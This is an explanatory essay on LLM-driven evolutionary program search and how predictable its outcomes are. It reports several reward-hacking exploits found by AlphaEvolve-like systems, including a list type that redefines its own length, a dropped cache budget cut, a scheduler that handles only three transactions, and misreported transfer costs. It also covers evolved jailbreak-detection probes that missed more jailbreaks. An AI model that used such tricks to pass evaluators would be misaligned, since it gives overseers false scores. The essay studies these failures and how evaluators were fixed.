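The best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched for shorter recipes and found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement for this case in 56 years. Larger matrices can be split repeatedly into blocks and multiplied with the same recipe, so the saving grows with their size. For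 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the new recipe needs 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each recipe to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so a recipe that was only approximately right could not pass.

The company has also used AlphaEvolve on practical problems. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's later review, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On a power-grid planning problem, it helped raise the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

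### Edits that hang together

An edit in genetic programming might replace 3\*y with x−1, whatever the rest of the program does. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AlphaEvolve's "intelligent, syntactically-aware modifications" with random character flips. Over 15 mutations to the matrix program, for example, the model replaced the optimiser, added random noise to help exploration and introduced a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole or half values. It also added settings to control the strength of each new feature.

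These changes depend on each other. A penalty that refers to a missing setting would crash the program, and a setting that nothing uses would have no effect. A language model can write both in one edit, while random mutation would have to happen to make both at once or pass through a useless intermediate step, as with the two-bit string that scores only when both bits are 1.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-like systems, covering five language models and 16 tasks. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's overall design were rarer but more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines that the models added exactly matched lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted.

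Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that a language model trained on human code tends to write code with similar traits, a bias that traditional genetic programming lacks. This probably makes strange designs less common. Nothing in Thompson's search favoured a clock over tangled feedback loops, whereas a language model starts from what programmers usually do. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, but for which nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

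### Loopholes that a programmer might think of

Familiar ideas can still combine into an unexpected exploit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) follows 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

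In one case, AlphaEvolve invented a new type of list "in which it updated the meaning of length". The programming language Python allows this because it finds an object's length by running code that the object's type supplies. If an evaluator scores a collection by its length, a short or empty collection of a specially written type can return a length of a million. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but it did not need to, because the evaluator relied on the candidate's own code for the score. Random mutation could in principle produce such a type, but it would have to assemble several lines of working code that do not improve the score until they are complete.

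Other exploits need no ingenuity. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for saving memory in language models. As a model reads a prompt, it stores data about each token (a word or part of a word) in a cache. Each evolved rule had to choose which tokens to keep within a fixed budget. One mutation deleted the few characters of code that cut the list of tokens to fit the budget. The rule then kept the whole cache and got an artificially high score. Genetic programming could easily have made the same deletion. The researchers changed the evaluator to reject any output of the wrong size before scoring it.

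Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found two more exploits when they checked the best programs from a large set of runs. One was in a task to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The winning program scored five times as high as the best of thousands of programs written without evolution, but it scheduled only three transactions. In the worst run, the exploit spread until the 69 best programs all used it, and over a third of all candidates got the same score.

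The other exploit was harder to catch. The task was to plan cheap transfers of data across a network, and each program submitted its plan together with a description of the network's links. The simulator calculated the bill from that description rather than from the real network, so a program could deliver all the data and still be charged a fraction of the true cost. The researchers had to compare the submitted network with the real one, because neither checking that the data had arrived nor running the program again would reveal the exploit.

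Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their work on 67 mathematical problems. One cause was what they call a leaky verifier, an evaluator that checks a general requirement only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every point tested, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. Cheating also occurred when cheap language models did part of the judging, because their answers were unreliable.

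An evolved program with access to files, other processes or a network may also be able to interfere with the computer that runs the test.

Dharna and colleagues argue that large AI models can "supercharge" older failures of this kind. The redefined list supports this, and Bäuerle and colleagues also think that exploits are particularly ingenious when a language model writes the mutations. Stronger models could plausibly find subtler loopholes, since they can use more programming tricks and the prompt can include what the evaluator rewards. But the evidence comes from individual cases, and none of the studies ran a weaker and a stronger model against the same flawed evaluator and counted the exploits. The missing cut in the cache rule suggests that many exploits will be ordinary mistakes that happened to raise the score.

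Customers increasingly write the evaluator. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve on Google's cloud service, and it became generally available in July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the language models, the program database and the prompts, but the customer is responsible for the evaluator. Bäuerle and colleagues' participants had an AI critic that looked for known loopholes before a run began, but exploits were still common.

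### Better scores, uneven gains

A program can also perform worse than expected in use without exploiting anything. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small classifiers that monitor a language model's internal activity. The probes had to detect when users asked Google's Gemini for help with a cyberattack. The search started from an existing design, and the table compares that design with two evolved ones on test data.

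| Probe | Overall weighted error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 3.53% | 88% | 2% |
| Early evolved version | 2.87% | 8% | 42% |
| Main evolved version | 2.53% | 5% | 11% |

Both evolved probes had a lower overall error than the starting design, mainly because they handled long prompts far better. The early version accounted for about two-thirds of the overall gain. But both probes missed many more jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers had not used jailbreaks to train or validate any of the probes. The overall error also counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so gains elsewhere could outweigh a large loss on jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues also designed a probe by hand, and its overall performance was statistically indistinguishable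 from that of the main evolved version.

Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar problem in programming contests, where the search used public scores but private tests decided the final result. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, meaning their gains did not carry over to the private tests. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

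### How readable are the winners?

Evolved code can be much easier to study than an evolved circuit. Thompson and Layzell needed years and specially built detectors to understand part of a 32-cell circuit. But when Romera-Paredes and colleagues read a FunSearch program for a problem related to cap sets, they noticed that it treated certain groups of positions alike. This revealed a previously unknown symmetry, and they got better results by restricting the search to solutions that had it.

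FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. The evolved rules did this only when the fit was very tight, and otherwise usually chose a bin with more space. This avoided leaving small gaps that nothing would ever fill. In a test with 100,000 items, the evolved rule used only 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the standard rule. A warehouse manager could follow the strategy without knowing how it evolved.

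Google DeepMind gives similar reasons for using the evolved job-scheduling rule, saying that human-readable code makes it easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. A company can also check an evolved design that is written in a standard form. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, and the new version had to pass tests to confirm that it still computed the same function. Google DeepMind later reported that a circuit design was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that engineers built it into the next generation of chips. The design was surprising but still usable, which it might not have been if its function had depended on stray capacitance.

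However, programs become harder to read as they grow. An AlphaEvolve experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, many thousands of lines long. Bäuerle and colleagues found that mathematicians mostly judged a run by its score chart, pictures and the objects the programs constructed. One mathematician could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy".

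How researchers set up the task also matters. FunSearch favours short programs that build a solution directly. AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that search for a solution, each starting from the best one found so far. Georgiev and colleagues explain that one slow call to a language model can then set off millions of quick trials, but that the resulting programs are hard to interpret. The mathematical object a program finds may still be easy to study. To get understandable programs, they instead asked for one that worked for many problem sizes and showed the model good solutions only for small sizes. This was harder, but it produced some of their most exciting results.

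### How much does the evolution add?

A language model can also write each program without seeing earlier attempts, which is called independent sampling. Researchers often compare evolutionary search with independent sampling by giving each the same number of attempts. Oved and colleagues argue that this is unfair because an evolutionary attempt uses more tokens. Its prompt contains earlier programs and grows during the run, while an independent attempt needs only the task description. When they counted tokens instead, one evolutionary attempt used between 16,000 and 39,000, about as many as six independent ones.

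The reanalysis covered 600 runs across five tasks and three evolutionary systems, all using GPT-5 mini. It removed exploits from both sides, then compared the best scores for equal numbers of tokens.

| Task | Independent samples for the price of one evolutionary attempt | Evolution's lead at equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points to avoid small triangles (Heilbronn problem) | 6.0 | 23% to 28% |
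| Planning data transfers | 5.8 | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles | 4.6 | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 7.2 | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 4.8 | About 0% |

Evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle formed by any three of them as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think this task offers a long path of improvements, so editing a good program keeps helping. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good and much cheaper.

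Independent sampling still involves selection, because the researchers generated thousands of programs and kept the best. It lacks inheritance, because no program builds on an earlier one. If its results come within 5% of evolution's, most of the capability on those tasks comes from what the model can write in one attempt and from an evaluator that can identify the best of many attempts. This selection can also favor exploits, so independent sampling needs a sound evaluator too.

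The comparison probably understates evolution's advantage. It covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary data, because the researchers had too few independent samples to match the rest. When the comparison ended, independent sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still gaining. The two mathematical tasks split the same way with a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but results with a third showed that the size of the lead also depends on the model. Even a small lead can matter, since one of AlphaEvolve's mathematical records improved a bound only from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

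Other evidence suggests that long evolutionary runs add less than their final scores imply. In Pelleriti and colleagues' mathematical runs, the best program was typically only six edits from the starting one. They also had a standard optimiser adjust only the numerical settings of programs from the middle of these runs, with 24 tests per program. This matched or beat the best score of the whole run in 13 of 15 cases. When they gave a model the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs again, it almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically earned 76% of the original score.

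People also contribute a good deal. Poudel and colleagues' final cache rule scored 84.6 on one test with 88% of the cache removed, compared with 69.2 for the best existing method in their comparison. But they had redesigned the search several times when it stalled or its rules failed at higher compression, choosing new signals for the rules to use. The rule that started the last round of evolution already scored about 91.2 on a test with less compression, and evolution raised this only to 91.4 by adjusting two of the rule's three weights.

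Georgiev and colleagues found that even a small hint could matter. They asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a kind of point set in finite geometry, and it fell well short of the best known result. They then reran the experiment and told it how small a set was possible, but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets, and eventually matched the known result in several ways.

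## Does more freedom for the search buy more capability at the price of predictability?

The usual claim that fewer restrictions on a search lead to better and less predictable designs holds for some searches but not others, depending on which restriction is lifted and how long the search then runs. The hint about Nikodym sets, for example, narrowed AlphaEvolve's search and improved its result.

### Two halves of the claim

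Suppose one engineer allows a set A of designs, and a colleague allows a larger set B that contains everything in A. Then

best score in B ≥ best score in A

because the best design in A is also in B. This half of the claim needs no evidence, but it concerns the best design that exists, which a search may never find.

Enlarging the set can also leave the designer knowing less about the winner beforehand. If every circuit in A waits for a clock, the first engineer knows that the winner will too, but the colleague doesn't know this if B also contains unclocked circuits. Enlarging the set can remove such guarantees but never add one. It also makes the list of possible winners longer. With no other information, it takes about 10 yes-or-no questions to identify one design among 1,000, and about 20 among a million.

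Other forecasts may not become less accurate. If B contains one design that is far better than the rest and easy to find, the colleague's search will return it almost every time. The resulting design may then be easier to predict than in A, where several designs might be nearly tied.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods, all of which use language models to search for programs. One task was to find a mathematical function that makes a certain constant as small as possible. When the function could have four adjustable terms, all three methods reached 0.3521, slightly better than the earlier record of 0.3523. When it could have eight, all three reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The researchers had also rescaled the terms to make the calculation more stable, so the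 extra terms may not account for all of the improvement.

They also tried the reverse on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Good solutions total about 2.64 and include circles with a radius of about 0.13. When the researchers banned radii above 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514.

In these tests a larger set produced better results, as expected from the inequality. The larger set did not make the score harder to forecast, since three different methods all gave 0.3482.

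### The case for a trade-off

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, see a "fundamental tension between creativity and control" in open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and varied results without a single fixed goal. The designer sets the conditions under which many products compete, rather than describing the product itself. They compare this role to regulating an economy. A small change in the conditions can affect the results through so many interactions that even its general effect may be impossible to foresee.

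The paper illustrates the tension between capability and predictability with two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and limits what they tell each other. The second society would probably make slow progress, while the first might also discover new weapons. The paper does not claim to offer a way to get the first society's benefits without its risks.

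Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence from living things. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused great damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. But breeders turned wolves into dogs, and produced tame foxes within 30 generations. The paper concludes that nobody yet knows whether the tension can be resolved.

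In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley, who bred the Picbreeder car, and Joel Lehman argue that a fixed objective can block discovery, because the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't look like progress. For example, if robots in a maze are scored on their straight-line distance from the exit, and the exit lies just behind a wall, selection favours robots that press up against the wall over robots that turn back and start on the long way round. Rewarding robots for reaching new places instead removes the advantage of staying at the wall. If this argument is right, a designer who stops demanding visible progress at every step can find things the search would otherwise miss, but will find it hard to say where the search is going.

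Both searches in the maze could consider the same robots and differ only in which ones they keep, so this freedom is different from having a larger set of designs. The inequality therefore doesn't show which search is better. In a maze without dead ends, the search that uses the distance score would probably reach the exit sooner.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, go further and derive unpredictability from a definition of open-endedness. They imagine an observer who studies a system's output up to some time t and then stops learning. The system counts as novel only if, for every future output, there is a later one that this observer predicts even less well:

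for every t′ > t, there is a t\* > t′ such that error(t, t\*) > error(t, t′)

Here error(t, t′) is the expected error when an observer who stopped learning at time t predicts the output at time t′.

Any system that meets this condition is unpredictable by definition. But the condition does not require capability, and a program that produced ever stranger wallpaper patterns might satisfy it. Under the definition's second condition, an observer who has watched for longer must predict any given later output better, so open-ended systems are hardest to predict for people who stop watching.

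Sheth and colleagues also propose an "impossible triangle", in which a system can't have speed, novelty and safety all at once. A search for new drugs, for example, may have to go slowly so that people can check what it finds. The argument that checking slows a search is plausible, but the paper does not measure the trade-off.

Thompson's search and FunSearch had fixed goals, so this definition doesn't cover them. Whether more freedom adds capability in searches like these, and how much predictability it takes away, has to be judged case by case.

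### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three 25-kilogram satellites, each about half a metre across. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues describe the contractor's hand-designed antenna as a quadrifilar helix, which has four coiled wires. A separate team used evolutionary search to design another antenna.

The evolved antenna that Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe had to send a strong enough signal in all directions between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, reflect little power back at two frequencies, weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide. Each candidate was a set of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". A program followed the instructions to build one arm, added three copies at right angles and simulated the result. The fitness function multiplied penalties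 for weak signals and reflected power, so lower scores were better. Reducing reflected power lowered the score sharply until a candidate met the requirement, then less sharply, and finally not at all.

While the first evolved antennas were going through flight tests, the mission moved to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to send some signal within 40 degrees of its axis, but a design with four symmetrical arms sends none straight along the axis. The team switched to a single arm and banned branches, which had been hard to manufacture accurately. They also changed the fitness function to reward a smooth signal pattern. Within a month they had a new design and a prototype.

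On a model of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, a pair with one of each kind achieved 80%, and a pair of evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's, partly because it needed no extra circuit to adjust the timing of signals between its wires. It was launched on 22 March 2006 and became the first evolved hardware in space.

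Freedom over the antenna's shape clearly helped, but the comparison was with only one contractor's design, so another engineer might also have reached 93%. The search was still quite restricted, because the team chose the type of antenna and the number of arms, and later banned branches.

Linden and colleagues describe the antenna's shape as unusual, organic-looking and unlikely to come from an expert designer. Nobody could have predicted it before the run. But engineers knew before the launch that the antenna met its requirements, because they had tested it in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves. The requirements were also a better guide to performance than to shape. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team had used two evolutionary algorithms with different encodings and fitness functions for the original orbit, and both produced designs good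 enough to build and test.

### A tenth dimension of entanglement

A designer can be wrong about what a restriction would rule out. Mario Krenn had assumed a limit of nine dimensions of entanglement, but his search over quantum experiments found ten. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes the program, Melvin. It randomly arranged ordinary optical parts, such as mirrors, beam splitters and holograms, calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce, and reported the arrangements that met the researchers' criteria. Melvin was not an evolutionary algorithm in the usual sense.

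Entangled photons give matching results when measured, and the number of dimensions is the number of ways they can match. For example, a pair that can be both red, both green or both blue has three-dimensional entanglement. The experiments used the twist of the light wave instead of its colour. Melvin had about 10^15 arrangements to choose from. In about 150 hours on a laptop, it found experiments for 51 kinds of entanglement, including one in which a single photon was entangled with the others in ten dimensions.

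Krenn's limit of nine assumed that each of the two crystals would supply one pair of photons. Dharna and colleagues explain that Melvin instead arranged the parts so that all the photons came from either the first crystal or the second, in a quantum superposition of the two possibilities. Which crystal the photons came from then became another property that could carry entanglement.

Krenn had assumed the limit but had not written it into the program. A programmer who was sure of it might well have done so to save computing time on arrangements that seemed impossible. Melvin would then have missed the result, and nobody would have known that the restriction had excluded it.

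The 2015 paper describes many of Melvin's techniques as "challenging to understand", but Krenn and the physicist Anton Zeilinger worked this one out after a few days of discussion. Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) then explained the principle in *Entanglement by Path Identity*. The paths of photons from different crystals are lined up so that no one can tell which crystal produced them. The researchers extended the technique by hand to larger numbers of photons and to two-photon states with any number of dimensions.

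The work also led to an unexpected link with graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. When the researchers counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four pair sources, they got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240, and an online encyclopedia of sequences showed that these numbers also appear in graph theory. Physicists now translate questions about such experiments into graphs, and several groups have observed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory.

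People could understand Melvin's results because its freedom was limited. It could arrange the parts in any way, but physicists already knew what each part did and could read the program's symbolic algebra at every step. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) says that people can often interpret the results of searches over discrete arrangements like these.

### Restrictions that improved the result

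FunSearch provides evidence that more freedom can either help or hinder a search. Earlier searches for large cap sets in eight dimensions considered only certain kinds of construction. Romera-Paredes and colleagues dropped those restrictions, and FunSearch found its record set of 512 lists. On a related problem, they got better results by adding a restriction.

The related problem is how fast the largest cap sets grow. For lists of n numbers, the largest cap set has roughly Cⁿ members when n is large, and mathematicians had proved that C is at least 2.2180 and at most 2.756. They raise the lower bound by finding "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones.

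| Search | Admissible set found | C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier work | – | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch without required symmetry | 792 lists of 12 numbers | 2.2184 |
| FunSearch with required symmetry | 3,003 lists of 15 numbers | 2.2195 |
| FunSearch with required symmetry | 237,984 lists of 24 numbers | 2.2202 |

The required symmetry came from the program for the 792 lists, which treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. Rotating the numbers within any group left the set unchanged. Requiring this symmetry leaves a search with far fewer decisions, because accepting one list can automatically add up to 80 others (there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations of rotations).

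According to the supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, FunSearch found the full set of 3,003 lists in two of five runs with the symmetry requirement, but never without it. This doesn't contradict the inequality. Since 3,003 is the largest possible size for that kind of set, dropping the requirement could not have improved the best score and would only have added candidates to search through.

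Requiring the symmetry would rule out more than 99% of the full 792-list sets, but all three of the unrestricted runs that succeeded had found symmetric sets anyway. FunSearch favours short programs, and a symmetric set takes less code to describe, so the requirement mostly removed solutions that FunSearch was unlikely to find. The researchers also knew before the run began that any set it found would have the symmetry, so capability and predictability increased together.

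The fixed skeleton around FunSearch's evolved function had a similar effect. Romera-Paredes and colleagues accepted that it may limit which programs the search can discover, but found that it improved results by letting the language model concentrate on the critical part. None of five runs without the skeleton found the full set of 3,003 lists.

A designer can also make some solutions more likely without ruling any out. Melvin could store a successful arrangement and reuse it as a single part, so a combination that had needed several lucky random choices now needed only one. The researchers tested this on four related tasks with about 10^22 possible arrangements. Without stored parts, Melvin failed to solve two of the tasks in 250 hours. With them, it solved all four in each of ten runs, never taking more than about eight hours.

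Advice in a prompt works in much the same way, but it has to suit the search. Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve expert hints about packing circles, such as trying larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve matched its best published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made the two simpler methods perform slightly worse.

### A thousand designs or a million

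Whether a freer search finds better designs depends on how long it runs, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a restricted space has 1,000 designs, of which ten score 90. A free space has 1,000,000 designs, including the same ten and another ten that score 100. All other designs in both spaces score zero. Each search draws designs at random, with replacement, and keeps the best.

With 500 draws, the restricted search has a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding a design that scores 90. In the free space, only 20 designs in a million are good, so 500 draws have a 1% chance of finding one.

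| Draws | Restricted search: best is 90 | Free search: best is 100 | Free search: best is 90 | Free search: finds neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 39% | 24% | 37% |
| 500,000 | Almost 100% | 99% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |

The free space contains better designs than the restricted one, but a search of only 500 draws is unlikely to find them. On average, the free search overtakes the restricted one at about 126,000 draws.

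The free search's score is easy to predict for the shortest and longest runs in the table. It is almost certainly zero after 500 draws and 100 after 500,000. It is hardest to predict in between, when the search is long enough to find something good but too short to do so reliably. A designer who lifts a restriction and sees erratic results may need a longer run.

Someone with 500,000 draws can also compromise by using the first 500 on the restricted space, which will almost certainly produce a 90, and the rest on the free one. The FunSearch researchers used the opposite order. They searched freely on a small version of the problem, learned which restriction seemed harmless, and applied it to larger versions where a free search was unlikely to succeed.

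Evolution does not draw at random, so the break-even point in a real search could be very different. A larger space may contain intermediate designs that lead towards the best ones, in which case freedom becomes an advantage much sooner, but it may also contain more dead ends.

### When the trade-off appears

A restriction reduces capability only if it excludes designs that are better than anything it allows and that the search could have found. Krenn's assumed limit would have excluded such designs. The symmetry requirement did not exclude any result better than 3,003 lists.

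Lifting a restriction always means knowing less in advance about the winner's form. At a minute per design, a person could review the restricted space in the example in about 17 hours, but the free one would take almost two years without a break. This loss may not matter much. The NASA team could not foresee the antenna's shape, but they could measure nearly everything they needed from it. When they learned that branches were hard to manufacture, they regained control over branching with a single rule.

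The more serious loss is of a guarantee that the restriction provided and the evaluator does not check. An ordinary clocked design would have given Thompson's circuit a time reference that barely changed with the chip's temperature. The evolved circuit had no such reference, but this did not affect its score because the fitness function did not reward having one.

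## How far can the outcome of an evolutionary run be predicted?

Someone planning an evolutionary run might want to predict how well the winner will score, how it will work, or what it will do in conditions that the evaluation didn't cover. When researchers repeat a run with new random seeds, the final scores are often close together. The winners' mechanisms vary more, and their performance in new conditions can vary more still. There are exceptions, including tasks where a run is about as likely to fail as to succeed.

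### Twenty runs and four mechanisms

Suppose an engineer evolves a timer circuit 20 times, changing only the seed. Every winner scores above 95 out of 100. Eight of them use mechanism A, six use B, four use C and two use D. Entropy measures how uncertain the next run's mechanism is:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p = 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.85 bits

Here p is each mechanism's share of the runs. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally common mechanisms would have 2 bits, so the engineer knows little more than that there are four possibilities. Guessing A, the most common mechanism, would be wrong 60% of the time. But the engineer can be almost certain whether the next winner will score above 95.

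Twenty runs can't rule out occasional failures or a rare fifth mechanism. If 14% of all runs fell short of 95, 20 runs in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time. A fifth mechanism that arose in one run in 20 would have a 36% chance of not appearing in any of the 20 runs.

Now suppose that the evaluator tested every circuit at room temperature, and that A and C also keep time in a hot room but B and D do not. The next winner has a 40% chance of failing in the heat, which is 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Its score doesn't help predict whether it will fail, because winners of all four kinds score above 95. An engineer who identified its mechanism could predict this, but only if they understood how heat affects each mechanism. Thompson and Layzell never found out what kept time in the tone circuit.

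### Fifty populations and one hard function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues ran a real experiment of this kind with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. An organism received extra processing time, and so copied itself faster, if it performed any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings.

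The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was "nand", which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nand operations, plus other instructions to move the data.

Of 50 populations that differed only in their seeds, 23 evolved EQU. A forecast for one population would therefore have been little better than a guess. A forecast for a group would have been much better, since another 50 populations would very probably include between 13 and 33 successes. The successful populations had little else in common:

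| First program to perform EQU | Range across the 23 populations |
|---|---|
| Mutational steps from the ancestor | 51 to 721 |
| Length in instructions | 49 to 356 |
| Instructions that EQU needed | 17 to 43 |
| Simpler functions its parent performed | 4 to 8 (out of 8) |

In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough to produce EQU. Each of the eight simpler functions was missing from at least one of the 23 parents, so none of them was essential. Lenski and colleagues conclude that any particular path to EQU is extremely unlikely, but that there must be very many paths.

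The researchers traced one population's path to the function EQU, which first appeared at step 111. The mutation at step 110 had destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genome. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it. Anyone predicting from fitness scores would have expected this lineage to fail, one step before it evolved EQU.

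Changing the rewards had a more predictable effect. Lenski and colleagues tried 36 variations in which one or two of the simpler functions earned no reward, and 34% of populations still evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, although these populations tested more programs on average. The researchers had expected a large drop, because selection would no longer preserve the simpler functions that EQU builds on. They understood the search well enough to predict this effect, though not which populations would evolve EQU.

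Winners can also differ in their overall survival strategy. White and Adami, in *Bifurcation into functional niches in adaptation*, studied 501 replicate populations of digital organisms in an environment that allowed at least two strategies. Organisms could copy themselves quickly, or they could become complex, live longer and copy themselves more slowly.

### Small differences that add up

In *Replaying the Tape* (1998), Taylor and Hallam ran another system of self-copying programs 19 times with different seeds to see how the runs would diverge. In every run, the population soon reached its limit of 800 and then stayed at roughly 700 to 800. The programs' ages at death were also similar across runs. But on measures such as program length, copying time and diversity, each run differed significantly from about a third to a half of the others.

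Taylor and Hallam then compared how much each measure changed from one sample to the next, and almost all the differences between runs disappeared. They infer that all the runs behaved in the same general way, but small differences accumulated into different outcomes. With only ten samples per run, the test could have missed modest differences in behaviour.

They also suggest a rule of thumb of at least nine runs in all. If a repeat run has at most a two-thirds chance of resembling the original, eight repeats have at least a 96% chance of including one that differs. Nine runs are enough to reveal common alternatives but not rare ones. A team would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs, and 299 for one that occurs in 1%.

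Experiments with living things show a similar pattern. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, surveyed 51 laboratory studies and found that populations evolving under the same conditions tend to match more closely in overall fitness than in their traits or genes. Populations with similar fitness in those conditions often differ more in others. In the longest experiment, 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved for more than 65,000 generations from a single ancestor. Most have reached very similar fitness, though the populations' performance varies considerably on other food sources. The same genes have often mutated in different populations, but rarely at the same point in the DNA.

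Unlike the others, one of the 12 populations began to feed on citrate after about 31,000 generations, though the chemical had been in every flask from the start. Blount and colleagues describe how researchers revived frozen samples from 16 points in that population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability reappeared only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation had apparently made it possible. At the outset, a forecaster would have had no reason to pick that population, but a sample from generation 20,000 was more likely to evolve the ability than one from generation 10,000.

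Forecasts based on scores partway through a run can be wrong. In a second population, a lineage that had been less fit than a rival eventually drove it to extinction. In replays, the eventual winner was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a similar test for open-ended AI search: running the search for a while, then forking it into copies with different seeds. In the timer example, forks from generation 0 would split 40, 30, 20 and 10% among the four mechanisms. If every fork from generation 500 ended in mechanism B, uncertainty about the outcome would have fallen from 1.85 bits to nearly zero by that generation. The engineer could then stop the run early if B was unacceptable.

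A search may also start from the winner of an earlier search. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami moved adapted digital organisms into new environments. The organisms adapted quickly, but their history still affected their fitness, especially when the new environment resembled the old one. Knowing the new environment would therefore not be enough to predict the result.

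### Forty runs with a language model

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), which compared evolution with independent sampling at equal cost, also measured how much evolutionary runs vary. The study ran each of three evolutionary strategies 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 steps per run. Published comparisons usually rely on one run, or at most three. The table shows the results for one strategy, EvoX.

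| Task | Average run | Best of 40 runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling language-model requests | 26.254 | 26.256 | 0.01% |
| Packing circles | 2.6141 | 2.6360 | 0.8% |
| Scheduling transactions | 4,255 | 4,386 | 3% |
| Heilbronn problem | 0.02955 | 0.03523 | 19% |
| Planning data transfers | 0.00119 | 0.00182 | 53% |

One run was enough to forecast EvoX's score almost exactly on the first task, but it would have been a poor guide to what 40 runs could find on the last. EvoX had the worst average of the three strategies on that last task but the best single result. An exploit may partly explain this reversal. In the later cost comparison, which used the same tasks, strategies and number of runs, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX's top program for data transfers had misreported its costs.

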